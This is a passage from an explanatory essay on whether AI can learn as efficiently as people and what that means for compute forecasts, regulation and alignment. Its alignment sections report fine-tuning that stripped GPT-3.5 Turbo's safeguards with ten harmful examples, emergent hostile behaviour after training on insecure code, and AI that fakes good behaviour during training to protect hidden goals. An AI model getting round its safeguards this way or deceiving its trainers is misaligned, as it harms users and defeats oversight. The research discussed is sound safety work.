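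Knoche replies that making AI more sample-efficient requires more computation. He estimates that training a human-level AI will take at least a thousand times more computation than the best consumer graphics card could supply. One of his examples is synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Zitong Yang and colleagues described in 2025. They trained a model to write one document from a related one, then used it to write new documents based on the same collection. On question-answering tests, this gave up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given, but it took extra computation to find the related documents and write the new ones.

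Some methods save both data and computation. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes a model first trained on about 160 million tokens of patterns generated by simple rules. The patterns contained no language, yet the model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one trained from scratch. Knoche accepts that such methods exist but expects researchers to run out of them.

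The disagreement depends on how much computation the brain does for each thing it learns from, which can be estimated roughly. The balanced model above does about 5.5 × 10^12 operations per token. The table compares this with the brain's operations up to age 18, first per word, assuming 200 million words, and then per image patch, assuming one small image per waking second. Image patches are the unit used earlier to count visual input.

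| Assumed speed of the brain | Operations by age 18 | Operations per word, compared with the model | Operations per image patch, compared with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 a second (Cotra) | 5.7 × 10^23 | 520 times | 1.5 times |
| 10^14 a second (one gaming card) | 5.7 × 10^22 | 52 times | 0.15 times |

If only words count as data, the brain does far more computation per word than the model, even at Byrnes's low estimate of its speed, so Knoche's explanation could be right. If everything the child sees counts, the brain does about as much computation on the same amount of data as the model, or less, and must be getting more out of each operation. Hardware forecasts therefore depend on what counts as data, and there is no agreement on that.

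Byrnes's argument requires that the learning algorithm account for much of people's learning speed and that the brain do little computation. He relies mainly on the second claim, which no experiment on learning speed can establish. The range of recent subjects people can learn is the best support for the first, and the evidence from walking and games supports it least. Knoche's argument requires that prior knowledge and extra computation explain nearly all of that speed. The results from EMPA and from the language models that Botos and colleagues tested are good evidence for this in games, but the evidence from language is weaker.

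### An undiscovered principle

Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that he expects an AI that learns as well as a person in "like 5 to 20" years, or between about 2030 and 2045. He thinks some principle of machine learning remains undiscovered, or at least unpublished. He has opinions about what it is but would not discuss them. He takes the existence of people as proof that such learning is possible. He expects current methods to keep improving for a while and then "peter out".

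He also said that neurons might do more computation than researchers think, which would make the task harder. The table's figures for the brain would then be too low, and some of what looks like a better principle would be the result of extra computation.

His forecast relies on his argument from mathematics and coding, which the evidence from schools only partly supports. It also rests on a principle nobody has published, so it is hard to check. A range of 15 years seems fair given that uncertainty.

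Safe Superintelligence has raised $3 billion to look for the principle. Sutskever argues that this buys more research than it seems to, because larger companies spend much of their money on serving customers and showing that a new idea works doesn't require the largest computers. The researchers who introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 graphics processors in any experiment. Sutskever reported "quite good progress" over the previous year but gave no results.

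Other new companies have made learning from less data their aim:

- Ndea, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2025, combines neural networks with program synthesis, in which a system searches for a short program that explains a few examples.
- Flapping Airplanes started in January 2026 with $180 million to develop models that need far less training data.
- Q Labs has the clearest measured result, the tenfold saving in *NanoGPT Slowrun*.

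Q Labs' saving may not carry over to large models, because a method's benefit changes with scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a large one four times as efficient. Presumably a method can also help less at larger scale, so a result with 100 million tokens is weak evidence about training on trillions.

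### Profits without human-like learning

In June 2026, Patel argued in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that AI companies can do very well without matching human sample efficiency. A person who had to read every public code repository to become a competent programmer would never be worth training, but a company can spread the cost of training a model this way over billions of uses. If teaching a model one skill cost $100 million, the cost would be ten cents per use over a billion uses.

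This works best for common tasks, because developers can prepare a model for them in advance. Jobs that keep producing unfamiliar problems are harder, and Patel counted software engineering among them. He offered to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than in 2026. For the remaining jobs, he said, the labs plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency.

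Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

The June argument depends on only one result about people, that their advantage in marginal sample efficiency is real, and even that result hardly affects the profits. The November forecast depends even less on results about people. A model can practise mathematics against an automatic proof checker as often as its developers can afford, so it can improve without learning from few examples. Forecasting expert performance in every field is a larger step, because most fields have no such checker. In those fields, either automated researchers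 would have to find a way to learn from little data, or someone would have to collect a great deal of data in each one.

### Whether a lack of data would stop an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a period of accelerating progress in which AI systems improve AI research, which in turn produces better AI systems. A shortage of data could limit it, since today's methods need many examples of each job. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that this would slow the explosion but not stop it.

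Forethought expects AI systems to reach superhuman ability at AI research first, inside a data centre, and then to design a learning algorithm at least as sample-efficient as people. After that, companies could collect enough examples of other jobs in a few months. Learning algorithms transfer well, even though trained networks transfer badly. One algorithm mastered both chess and Go, and the transformer, which researchers designed for text, also handles images and sound.

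Two things would slow the early stages. AI systems understand today's methods because of millions of human-written explanations, and a method they had just invented would have none. Companies also improve their training data by drawing on human experts, who can't demonstrate work better than their own. Forethought replies that each handicap applies about equally at every step, so progress would still accelerate.

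The reasoning is easiest to see as a sum. If the first step takes a time T and each later step takes a fraction q of the time before it, all the steps together take

T + Tq + Tq² + … = T / (1 − q)

With T at 12 months and q at 0.7, the total is 40 months. If a shortage of data makes every step take 50% longer, the total rises to 60 months, but each step is still shorter than the last. If the slowdown instead grows by a factor g with each step, the ratio between steps becomes q × g, and once g exceeds about 1.43, each step takes longer than the one before. Forethought's conclusion therefore depends on the slowdown staying roughly constant, which nobody has been able to test.

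In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) objects to an earlier step in the plan. He argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data for their models to practise most things. Coding is an exception because the internet holds the work itself, while for most jobs it holds only descriptions and advice. Better sample efficiency can't help where there is effectively no relevant data. "There is no Github for closing a Series B", he writes. Github is a site where programmers share code, and a Series B is a stage of start-up funding.

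Reed thinks simulation doesn't solve this problem, because some of the data don't exist until customers, voters or rivals react. He compares relying on simulation to planning a long board game for weeks and finding the plan useless within minutes of play. He expects AI to become superhuman in most fields only as companies use it in them.

The evidence from cursor tasks and new drivers supports Reed's claim that practice is necessary, but people needed little of it. If a sample-efficient AI needed 1,000 hours of practice in each of 10,000 occupations, 10,000 copies working around the clock would complete the 10 million hours in about six weeks. If machines can learn as quickly as people, the need for practice delays superhuman ability across the economy by months, as Forethought expects.

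Reed's stronger objection is that researchers in a data centre would need a varied set of real problems to tell which of two learning algorithms was better. Some of the learning experiments support this view, since practice with cursor rotations or with Harlow's pairs of objects prepared learners for new problems of the same kind. If general learning ability depends on varied experience, a system developed in a data centre may learn only the kinds of thing found there. Forethought notes that AI companies would have some real tasks for checking their algorithms, but nobody knows how many would be enough.

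### Less computation or less data

Training now takes much less computation to reach a given result. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the amount needed every two to three and a half years. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that for language models the amount had halved about every eight months since 2012.

Progress seems to have sped up again in 2026. In November, OpenAI published the perplexity of 13 of its base models, which have only been pretrained, on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is on average, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.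 Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year and then by 14% a year.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the published loss curve as settling whether pretraining still improves models. The curve is weaker evidence about why, because a larger model, more text and better methods can each lower the loss, and it doesn't separate their effects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who thinks that more efficient use of computation is a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

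*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. The company could then have used computing power it had already built up for several larger runs in quick succession. That would produce the same bend in the curve, but progress would slow again afterwards. There are so few models after the bend that both explanations fit.

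Neither account implies that the newer models needed less data. They may have read more text, or text closer to OpenAI's code. Forethought suspects that much of the measured progress in efficiency came from better data, and Reed cites two other researchers who agree. Better data work somewhat like a better teacher, in that the learner gets more from each example, but a person or another model had to prepare the examples. Patel also doubts that sample efficiency in training has improved much in recent years.

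Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The need for examples is most obvious at this stage, where the thousands of attempts that Patel complains about happen. METR has noticed that two broader indexes of what models can do show no such break in trend. Its tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use extra output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The 2026 acceleration is therefore good evidence of better pretraining, but almost no evidence about how many examples a trained model needs to learn a new skill.

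### Rules that count computation

Governments that want to regulate the most capable models have often identified them by training computation, because it is easier to measure than ability. California's SB 53, for example, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fall below that threshold, including some that advanced the state of the art. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He also wants rules to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

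International agreements face a similar problem. In one proposal that backslashN describes, researchers could publish algorithmic advances freely while inspectors monitored every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. Each improvement in efficiency would lower that size threshold, so inspectors would have to monitor smaller clusters too.

How much further training computation could fall depends on the dispute between Byrnes and Knoche. A training run of 5.7 × 10^22 operations would use about 1/175 of the computation in even Anthropic's proposed threshold, and Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford one. He therefore thinks that today's efforts to regulate large data centres would do little once such a method was known. If Knoche is right that learning from less data takes more computation, the most sample-efficient systems would be among the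 easiest to detect during training. Knoche is less sure that they would be easy to detect after training, because a finished model can be much smaller than the system that produced it and might run on a gaming card.

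## Whether human sample efficiency matters for alignment

*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues of the UK AI Security Institute, defines alignment as the problem of ensuring that AI systems behave in ways that people prefer. Human sample efficiency may matter for alignment because people learn values as well as skills, apparently from little instruction. Sutskever told Patel that AI systems are fragile both at learning human values and at acting on them. He suggested that both weaknesses might be cases of unreliable generalisation, or failure to apply what a system has learned to new situations. If so, whatever lets people generalise well might help with alignment. Sutskever also said that nobody can yet tell what would happen if AI generalised much better.

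### Values learned from little instruction

People can teach each other without the checkable rewards that reinforcement learning usually needs. Patel gave the example of young researchers who pick up a senior colleague's way of working by seeing that colleague's code and hearing how they think. To teach a model the same thing, developers have to build a series of tasks and score the model on each one.

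Sutskever credits fast human learning to the value function, a sense of how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever considers this sense very robust in people, apart from problems such as addiction, and suspects that emotions are part of it. He recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling emotion after brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever thinks emotions still work in the modern world because they are simple, although hunger is a poor guide where food is plentiful. One case recalled from memory is weak evidence for a theory of values, and at most it shows that good reasoning alone doesn't produce good decisions.

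Some alignment researchers go further and argue that people are the only known general intelligences that care about particular things and about each other, so some process that produces such values must exist, and researchers could study it as aircraft designers studied birds. Critics reply that people treat each other well partly because they have similar amounts of power, and that they often treat animals badly. Social norms and institutions also restrain people, but AI systems remain largely outside them, as Voudouris and colleagues point out. These are good reasons not to expect a copy of a human learner to stay safe once it is far more powerful than everyone around it, but weaker reasons not to study people. Some people do care about much weaker beings, and something in their brains and upbringing must explain why.

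Human values also vary more than "robust" suggests. In 2001, Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported on a bargaining game played in 15 small-scale societies. One player offers to share a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The average offer in each society ranged from 26% to 58% of the money. Some of that variation may reflect what players expected others to accept, but it suggests that children learn a good deal about fairness from the people around them.

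If people learn values quickly because of an inherited prior, an AI with the human learning algorithm but without that prior might not learn them at all. If the speed comes mostly from the algorithm, an AI that had the algorithm and grew up among people might learn their values much as a child learns their language.

Research on infants has not settled which is right. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed babies a scene in which one character helped a climber up a hill and another pushed it down. Fourteen of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds then reached for the helper, which looked like a moral preference that needs almost no teaching. But in a replication published in 2024, 37 laboratories tested hundreds of infants and only 49% chose the helper, about what chance would give.

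### Inherited social drives

Byrnes argues that a learning algorithm alone would not make an AI care about anyone. He thinks the brain's steering subsystem sends some rewards that are social. People feel good when a friend is happy and bad when a friend suffers, even if the friend is far away and they only hear about it. The reward must therefore respond to what a person believes, not only to what they see and hear. An AI with the same algorithm but different rewards could learn as fast as a person and understand people very well, yet be indifferent to them.

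There is some evidence that concern for others is partly inherited. In 2005, Essi Viding and colleagues studied 3,687 pairs of seven-year-old twins in Britain. They attributed about two-thirds of the difference between the most callous children and the rest to genes. This result is about differences between children, so it doesn't show how most people come to care about others.

Sutskever also believes that evolution built in people's desire for good standing with others, though he finds it mysterious how. Genes could connect a smell sensor to the neurons that signal reward, but the body has no sensor for being respected, so the brain has to work that out from many clues. He considered whether evolution might have marked a certain place in the cortex as important, since most brain areas sit in about the same place in everyone. He rejected the idea because children who lose half their brain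 still develop all the usual areas in the other half.

Marblestone describes a model of infant learning in which simple detectors for faces and movement lead a learner to the idea of a hand and then of a gaze. This suggests a partial answer, that a crude built-in signal can pick out examples of something complex and the learner can then learn from those examples. Nobody has shown that social standing works this way.

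Patel sees a hopeful precedent for alignment in the human brain. The brainstem can't understand what success means in a modern society, yet it uses emotions to get the far more capable cortex to pursue it. But these emotions have served evolution's criterion, the number of surviving descendants, much less reliably. For example, people enjoy sex but use contraception to avoid having children.

If Byrnes is right, the part of the human prior that matters most for alignment may be a small set of rewards that takes up little of the genome's capacity. Developers would have to work out those rewards and build them in, even if they also found a better learning algorithm. His driving challenge doesn't test for such rewards, because an AI could pass it without having any values worth copying.

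The main reply is that language models learn from text by people who have social drives. The text describes kindness, guilt and fairness in great detail, so a model can learn what people value without having felt anything. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* adds that an AI's motives need not be especially human-like, as long as they produce safe behaviour whenever the AI could go rogue. The essay concedes that this doesn't remove the risk of an AI that behaves well only to protect its real goals during training, or one that finds the nearest harmful plan its rules happen to allow.

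The reply works best for systems trained mainly on human text. It is weaker for the systems Byrnes expects, which would learn mostly from their own experience and rewards.

### Fewer examples and more careful checking

Developers usually teach a model how to behave by rewarding outputs that people, or other models, rate highly. They use many examples, so each gets little attention, and mistakes get through. A learner that needed fewer examples would let people check each one more carefully. In 1,000 hours, experts could spend 36 seconds on each of 100,000 examples or an hour on each of 1,000.

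Checking a smaller training set more carefully reduces the harm from mistakes by less than it reduces their number. Suppose quick checks leave 5% of 100,000 examples wrong, and slow checks leave 0.5% of 1,000 wrong. The number of mistakes falls a thousandfold, from 5,000 to five. But a learner that needs a hundredth of the examples has to draw about a hundred times as much from each, so each mistake does more damage. The share of wrong examples matters most, and it falls only tenfold.

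Developers can already get part of this benefit from pretraining. In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. People judged its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. Only 13 of the examples dealt with safety, yet the model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive requests, including six of the ten with malicious intent. A few good examples taught the model a general manner of answering but left it unreliable on the kinds of requests an attacker would make.

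The bound in the first section shows why rare failures are hard to rule out with examples. With 1,024 candidate rules, 199 examples were enough for an error rate of 5%. For an error rate of one in a million, which may still be too high for a catastrophic mistake, the same formula gives

m ≥ 1,000,000 × (6.9 + 3.0)

or about 9.9 million examples. A better prior shrinks the first number in the brackets but does nothing about the factor of a million. A real learner may need far fewer examples, but developers couldn't be sure of that from the examples alone.

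The formula also assumes that later cases resemble the training examples. The most worrying cases are ones people can't check, such as a plan too complicated for them to follow. Training can reward good behaviour only where people recognise it, and they have to hope that it carries over to the cases they can't check. Some alignment researchers argue that a proposal should avoid relying on this, or should at least measure how well the behaviour carries over.

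Whether it came from a better prior or a better algorithm, more sample-efficient learning would help with careless or inconsistent ratings, but it wouldn't help people judge what they can't understand. If humans learn fast mostly because of prior knowledge, developers already have the main tool, which is broad pretraining. If humans learn fast mostly because of a better algorithm, most of the benefit has to wait until someone discovers a comparable one.

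### Learning moral judgements from human-like concepts

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) kept the learning algorithm the same and changed the prior. They wrote descriptions of 50 everyday actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a coffee. Groups of 20 people rated every action from 0 to 100 on morality and nine other scales, including honesty, fairness and difficulty. Another 200 people judged how similar pairs of actions were.

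A simple program then learned to choose moral actions. It predicted the score of an action from the scores of similar ones, using a fixed table of similarities. In the simplest case, the program has scores y₁ and y₂ for two actions and predicts the score of a third:

prediction = c(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + p)

Here c is the similarity between the new action and each known one, p is the similarity between the two known ones, and scores are negative for bad actions. Suppose the known actions are two small thefts with scores of −40 and −50, and p is 0.5. If people think the new action is much like theft and set c to 0.6, they predict a score of −36. A program that sees little resemblance and sets c to 0.1 predicts −6, which is almost neutral. The program has the same feedback and uses the same formula, but it predicts badly because its concepts are wrong.

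In each run, the program made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions, with a human score after each choice. It then made 1,000 more choices among the other 25 without further learning. The similarity tables came from 20 language models, and their rank correlations with human judgements ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Programs with more human-like tables chose better among the new actions. The tables' agreement with human judgements had a correlation of 0.63 with the average morality score and −0.69 with the number of bad choices, meaning actions that scored below 50.

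A control compared human similarity judgements with a table that treated actions as similar if their descriptions were about equally long:

| Source of the similarity table | Average morality score while learning | Bad choices in 1,000 while learning | Average morality score on new actions | Bad choices in 1,000 on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | 80.0 | 38 | 71.3 | 18 |
| Length of the description | 44.1 | 594 | 51.6 | 438 |

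When the program instead had to learn to prefer long descriptions, the length table did better during learning. A prior helps with tasks it fits, and human concepts fit human values. But more human-like tables didn't help the program predict how difficult people would find new actions, perhaps because difficulty depends on who is rating.

The main experiment gave every program 1,000 rounds of feedback on 25 actions, so it shows how well values generalise but shows little about how few examples a learner needs. A simulation with invented scores gives more direct evidence. Across more than 2,300 runs, programs with more accurate tables had to try fewer different actions before they reliably chose the best one. Below a certain accuracy, programs did worse with a table than without one, much as the princess misled people in the video game.

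The study is small, and the actions it covers are mostly minor. The raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States, and averaging their scores hides their disagreements. Still, it shows that an ordinary algorithm can learn moral judgements well if it starts with human-like concepts. If much of the speed of human learning comes from such concepts, developers could copy the relevant part of it by training on human material. A new algorithm that learned quickly from little human data might lack those concepts, and would then need far more feedback about values.

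Wynn and colleagues also had nine language models choose actions directly, with earlier scores listed in their input. The models made almost no immoral choices while learning, with most averaging fewer than one and the worst averaging 2.9. Their pretraining and later training had evidently taught them what people consider immoral, which supports the reply to Byrnes. The result doesn't show that they would act on that knowledge when more was at stake.

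### Why values may not improve along with ability

A model can know what people value without acting on those values. Some alignment researchers therefore expect better learning to improve an AI's abilities more than its values.

Suppose a quirk in the training data teaches a model that answers to logarithm problems almost always start with the digit 2. When the model relies on this habit to design a suspension bridge, the numbers don't fit together or the simulated bridge behaves strangely, so the model looks for the mistake and corrects it. Now suppose a flaw in the ratings teaches a model to make people emotionally dependent on it as well as to be kind. No calculation fails. The model may notice this tendency, but it will judge it by the values it already has, and it may see nothing to correct.

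Feedback corrects false beliefs more reliably than bad values. Almost any contact with the world penalises false beliefs, but only people's judgements penalise bad values, and raters often reward the wrong thing. Humans show a similar pattern. People learn to control the adrenaline that spoils their exam results because they want to pass, but they don't try to bring their enjoyment of sex back into line with reproduction.

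In 2024, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that alignment is likely to generalise further than ability. Judging a result is usually easier than producing it, as a reader can recognise a good novel without being able to write one. Developers also need much less data to train a reward model, a network that predicts which outputs people prefer, than to train the language model. On this view, an AI in an unfamiliar situation would often be able to predict which outcomes people would welcome before it could bring them about.

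Experiments so far suggest that values can generalise a long way, but not always in the intended direction. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, whereas the original model gave none. When the user in the training examples asked for flawed code to teach a security class, the training did not have this effect. The model trained on the original examples had apparently learned something about what kind of assistant it was, and not only how to write bad code.

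This result is evidence that values can spread from a few examples. It also shows that what the examples imply matters a great deal, since a learner that draws broad conclusions from little evidence will also do so when the evidence is bad. Millidge's argument is strongest on what models know about human values, and the logarithm argument is strongest on what would correct their motives, so both can be right.

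If people learn quickly mostly because of prior knowledge, the knowledge that helps an AI learn quickly will probably include a lot about human values, as long as it comes from people. A better learning algorithm wouldn't necessarily provide that knowledge. An AI using one would find mistakes like the logarithm habit sooner, but it would also learn faster from flawed ratings, so the quality of the ratings would matter more.

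### Systems that keep learning after release

Sutskever told Patel that he imagines releasing something like a superintelligent 15-year-old, eager and quick to learn but knowing little. It would then learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Companies today mostly test a model and then release it with its parameters fixed. Tests of Sutskever's learner would show how it behaved when it was released, but it might behave differently after a year of work. Patel added that copies of one system could learn different jobs and pool what they learned, which people can't do. Bad lessons could spread between copies in the same way.

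Sutskever now places more importance on releasing AI gradually and showing people what it can do. He would also like some limit on the power of the strongest systems, though he doesn't know how to set one.

A little further training can undo a model's safety training. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on only ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. The model already had the knowledge, and the examples only made it comply with harmful requests. A developer can make this harder by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

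O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained some on 550 billion tokens of ordinary text and others on the same kind of text after removing documents that might teach knowledge related to biological weapons. They used a list of key terms to flag suspicious documents. The stricter filter removed all of these, about 8% of the main collection. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed some of them and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

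After 10,000 further training steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text covering the missing material, the filtered models still knew much less about it than models trained on unfiltered text. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training.

This protection depends on the models learning slowly. On the earlier assumptions, school mathematics takes about 2.4 million words of lessons. If an AI could learn a subject of similar size from no more text than that, the 300 million tokens would shrink by a factor of about 125, to roughly a shelf of textbooks. The filtered models could also use dangerous information that appeared in their input, and none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined such documents with further training, which a fast learner would not need.

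If fast human learning comes mostly from prior knowledge, filtering out a subject should remain useful, because it also removes the background knowledge that would make the subject quick to learn. The results from filtered models are consistent with this, though those models use today's algorithms. But people use everything else they know to learn a new subject, and a large model with strong general science knowledge might fill the gap more easily than these small ones did. If human speed comes mostly from the learning algorithm, filtering would only delay a system that had a similar algorithm, and developers would need to control what the system could read after release.

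Current models have also learned much of what they know about human values from human text, so a system that needed less of it might be harder to align. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* makes the related argument that recent alignment results for language models, though welcome, may not carry over to future AI systems, because those systems may not be language models.

A model that needed only as much data as a person would have one advantage for safety, because its developer could choose and check all of its training data before release, including any text about how to treat people. A person may take in 200 million words by adulthood. At 250 words a minute, 100 people could read that many in about 133 hours each, or a little over three working weeks. Reading 40 trillion tokens would take them 200,000 times as long, so nobody can do this for a leading model today.
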